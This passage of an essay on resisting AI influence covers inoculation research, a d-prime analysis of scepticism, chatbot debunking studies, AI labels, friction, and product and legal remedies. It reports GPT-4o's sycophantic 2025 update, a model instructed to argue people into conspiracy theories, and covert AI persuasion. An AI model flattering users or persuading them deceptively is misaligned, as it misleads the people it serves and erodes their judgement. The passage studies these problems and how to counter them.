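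Students who had read no attack rated their agreement at about 12.6 out of 15. An attack without preparation reduced this to 6.6. Students who had first read supporting arguments ended at 7.4, but those who had read the refuted objections ended at 10.3, so this preparation prevented more than half of the loss. McGuire's explanation is that the mild attack makes people realise their belief is vulnerable, which motivates them to defend it, and the refutation shows them how. John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) combined the results of dozens of later experiments and found that inoculation reduced persuasion by about 0.43 standard deviations compared with no preparation.

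Nobody can refute every false story in advance, so Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek teach people to recognise the techniques that many false stories share. In their online game *Bad News*, players run a fake news site and gain followers by impersonating experts, stirring up anger and spreading conspiracy theories. In 2019 they reported that about 15,000 players rated manipulative posts as less reliable after playing, but the study had no control group.

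They later turned the techniques into videos of about 90 seconds. The one on false dilemmas uses a scene from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker tells his old teacher that anyone not with him is his enemy. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested the videos in six randomised experiments, and then as YouTube advertisements with 22,632 users. Within a day of seeing one, users were about 5% better on average at naming the technique in a sample headline. The benefit is small, though cheap to achieve. It is also easier for people to name a technique in a quiz than to notice it in an argument they want to believe.

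The benefit also fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of *Bad News* lasted for at least three months if they kept testing people, but had mostly gone after two months if they did not. In experiments with more than 11,000 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) traced much of the decline to forgetting and found that short reminders helped. The researchers call these reminders boosters, but the reminders work much like revision before an exam.

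### Better judgement or more doubt?

A person can reject more false headlines either by getting better at spotting them or by distrusting everything. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true headlines the person accepts, F is the share of false ones they accept, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose someone starts at the first row of this table:

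| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| After becoming more doubtful | 55% | 25% | 0.80 |
| After becoming a better judge | 70% | 25% | 1.20 |

If 5 in every 100 headlines are false, training that makes people equally more likely to reject any headline leads them to reject 19 extra true ones for each extra false one. A study that showed people only false headlines would miss this harm, and such training could appear to work as well as training that helps people tell true headlines from false ones.

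Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on inoculation games in this way and concluded that players had only become more doubtful. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and concluded instead that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable items without making them more distrustful overall. The newer analysis deserves more weight because it is larger and also covers videos, but one of its co-authors, van der Linden, helped invent the method. An experiment run by both groups, with a realistic share of true headlines, would be more convincing than another reanalysis.

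The distinction matters even more for chatbots, because most of what a good chatbot writes is true. A person trained only to distrust it would miss a lot of useful information to avoid a few errors.

### When a chatbot does the debunking

A chatbot can also argue people out of false beliefs. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, cite earlier research in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counter-evidence. Rani and colleagues wanted to know whether such conversations also teach people to spot false stories by themselves.

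For a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or AI-made. They discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds, then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it, according to MIT Media Lab. But in the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they got worse at recognising fakes.

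This is good evidence that the conversations did not teach the skill, but weaker evidence that they damaged it. Each unaided test had only four new items, and the average decline was well under one item per person. Everyone used the chatbot, so we can't tell whether people would have got worse without it, perhaps from boredom. The researchers had also removed the 6 items out of 55 that the chatbot misjudged, which no one does for people outside the laboratory.

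In medical terms, the chatbot worked as a treatment for particular false beliefs but not as a vaccine against new ones. It was instructed to persuade people of the right answer, which is an unlikely way to teach them to find it themselves. MIT News reports that some of its conversational strategies were associated with people later spotting falsehoods better on their own, and that the researchers think an AI can be a coach or a crutch depending on how it interacts with people. The next step would be to assign those strategies at random, because people who were already learning may have prompted different replies from the chatbot.

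### Warnings and friction

A one-paragraph warning stopped nearly all of the self-spreading texts in *Mind Viruses*, but it was tested on AI agents, and people respond less reliably. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect, even though almost everyone believed them.

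McGuire's theory suggests a reason. A label may put people on their guard, but it gives them no answer to the argument. The AI that beat elite debaters relied on making many factual claims, and knowing they came from an AI does not help anyone check them. Warnings about flattery may be just as weak. In the simulations of delusional spiralling described earlier, some simulated users still spiralled when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. A fair test of inoculation would show people a short, misleading AI argument with its flaws pointed out, then have them talk to a persuasive chatbot a week later.

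Friction works differently, because it changes what people do before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of adding friction with 199 people who were making decisions about meals with help from a simulated AI. People had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. They followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when it gave its answer with an explanation. But they least liked the designs that helped them most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

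This experiment is older than ChatGPT and involved small decisions, so it doesn't show whether friction prevents dependence over months. But it shows why companies may be reluctant to add friction. The first company to do so may lose users to a rival, since anyone who finds one chatbot annoying can open another in seconds. OpenAI's study mode, introduced in July 2025, guides students with questions, but they can turn it off. Many people in the experiments by Liu and colleagues just asked for answers, so an optional setting will probably miss most of those who need it.

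### Changing the product

Because a virus has no owner, anyone who takes the comparison too literally will focus on making users more resistant and overlook the companies that could change the chatbot.

OpenAI showed how quickly a developer can correct a model's influence at its source in April 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o days after its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A public education programme could not have protected hundreds of millions of users in a few days, and it would have left the cause in place.

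Experimental evidence also supports changing the model. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans. When instructed to argue for a theory, it increased belief about as effectively as it reduced belief when instructed to argue against one. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracy theories. That one-sentence instruction had a far larger effect than the labels in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but a propagandist who controls the instructions can leave it out.

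Companies can also limit the length of a chatbot's answers. This would make the chatbot less persuasive, as it did in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but also less informative, and most people asking about a tax form want the longer answer. A limit makes more sense when a campaign is using a chatbot to win votes than when a user has asked for an explanation.

Marketing affects how many people start using AI. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI made its paid version of ChatGPT free to American and Canadian university students until the end of May, which covered most of their final exams. In the model, a promotion like this is a common source, which can make AI use spread even where peer influence alone would let it die out. A university could offset some of the effect by holding exams without AI, but the company could move the offer to a different month.

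Since November 2025, New York has required makers of companion chatbots to remind users, at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a human. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 also requires a reminder to take a break when the user is known to be a minor. These are planned breaks like those Solé and Ruffini suggest, but the company is responsible for them instead of the user. The reminder that the chatbot is an AI is probably the weaker part, given how little the labels achieved and because users with a spiral persona already know it is an AI and are excited by that.

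Treating AI influence as a disease need not mean ignoring the companies that supply it, since many illnesses have suppliers. Tobacco is a better comparison than flu in this respect. People often start smoking because their friends do, many find it hard to stop, and companies profit from both tendencies. Governments responded with taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free buildings as well as warnings. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10% rise in price reduces tobacco consumption by about 4% in rich countries. But cigarettes damage most long-term smokers, while many people use chatbots without harm. A tax on all AI use would therefore be a poor remedy, though a rule about a particular design might be reasonable.

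### Who decides what counts as an infection?

Medical language can make it easier to override people's choices. Someone who regards a political opinion as an infection may feel entitled to isolate the people who hold it instead of answering them. The COVID-19 "infodemic" gives some grounds for worry. Human Rights Watch (2021), in *Covid-19 Triggers Wave of Free Speech Abuse*, reported that at least 83 governments had used the pandemic to justify violating the rights to free speech and peaceful assembly. Many of those governments would no doubt have silenced critics without the metaphor, and they had a real disease to use as an excuse.

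Solé and his colleagues do not call for this, but any policy based on their definition of dependence would need somebody to decide which skills people still have reason to keep. A teacher might want students to write essays unaided, while a dyslexic student might see the chatbot as the first thing that has let them write freely. Compulsory friction would treat that student's use of the chatbot as a symptom of dependence.

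Much of the public-health approach works by changing people's surroundings, which is a good reply to the charge that it must treat people as patients. A city can clean its water supply without inspecting anyone's beliefs or telling them how to live. Similarly, a government can require a company to test its chatbot for flattery without deciding which users are deluded. This is another reason to prefer changes to the product over campaigns to fix its users.

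It is less convincing as a reply to the charge of censorship. A chatbot's product is text, so a rule about the product can easily become a rule about what the chatbot may say. An order to stop chatbots from promoting a universal basic income would be censorship even if it applied only to companies. Rules about how chatbots persuade are safer than rules about content. For example, a ban on covert persuasion would have applied to the chatbot in the eight-week experiment whether it argued for or against a basic income.
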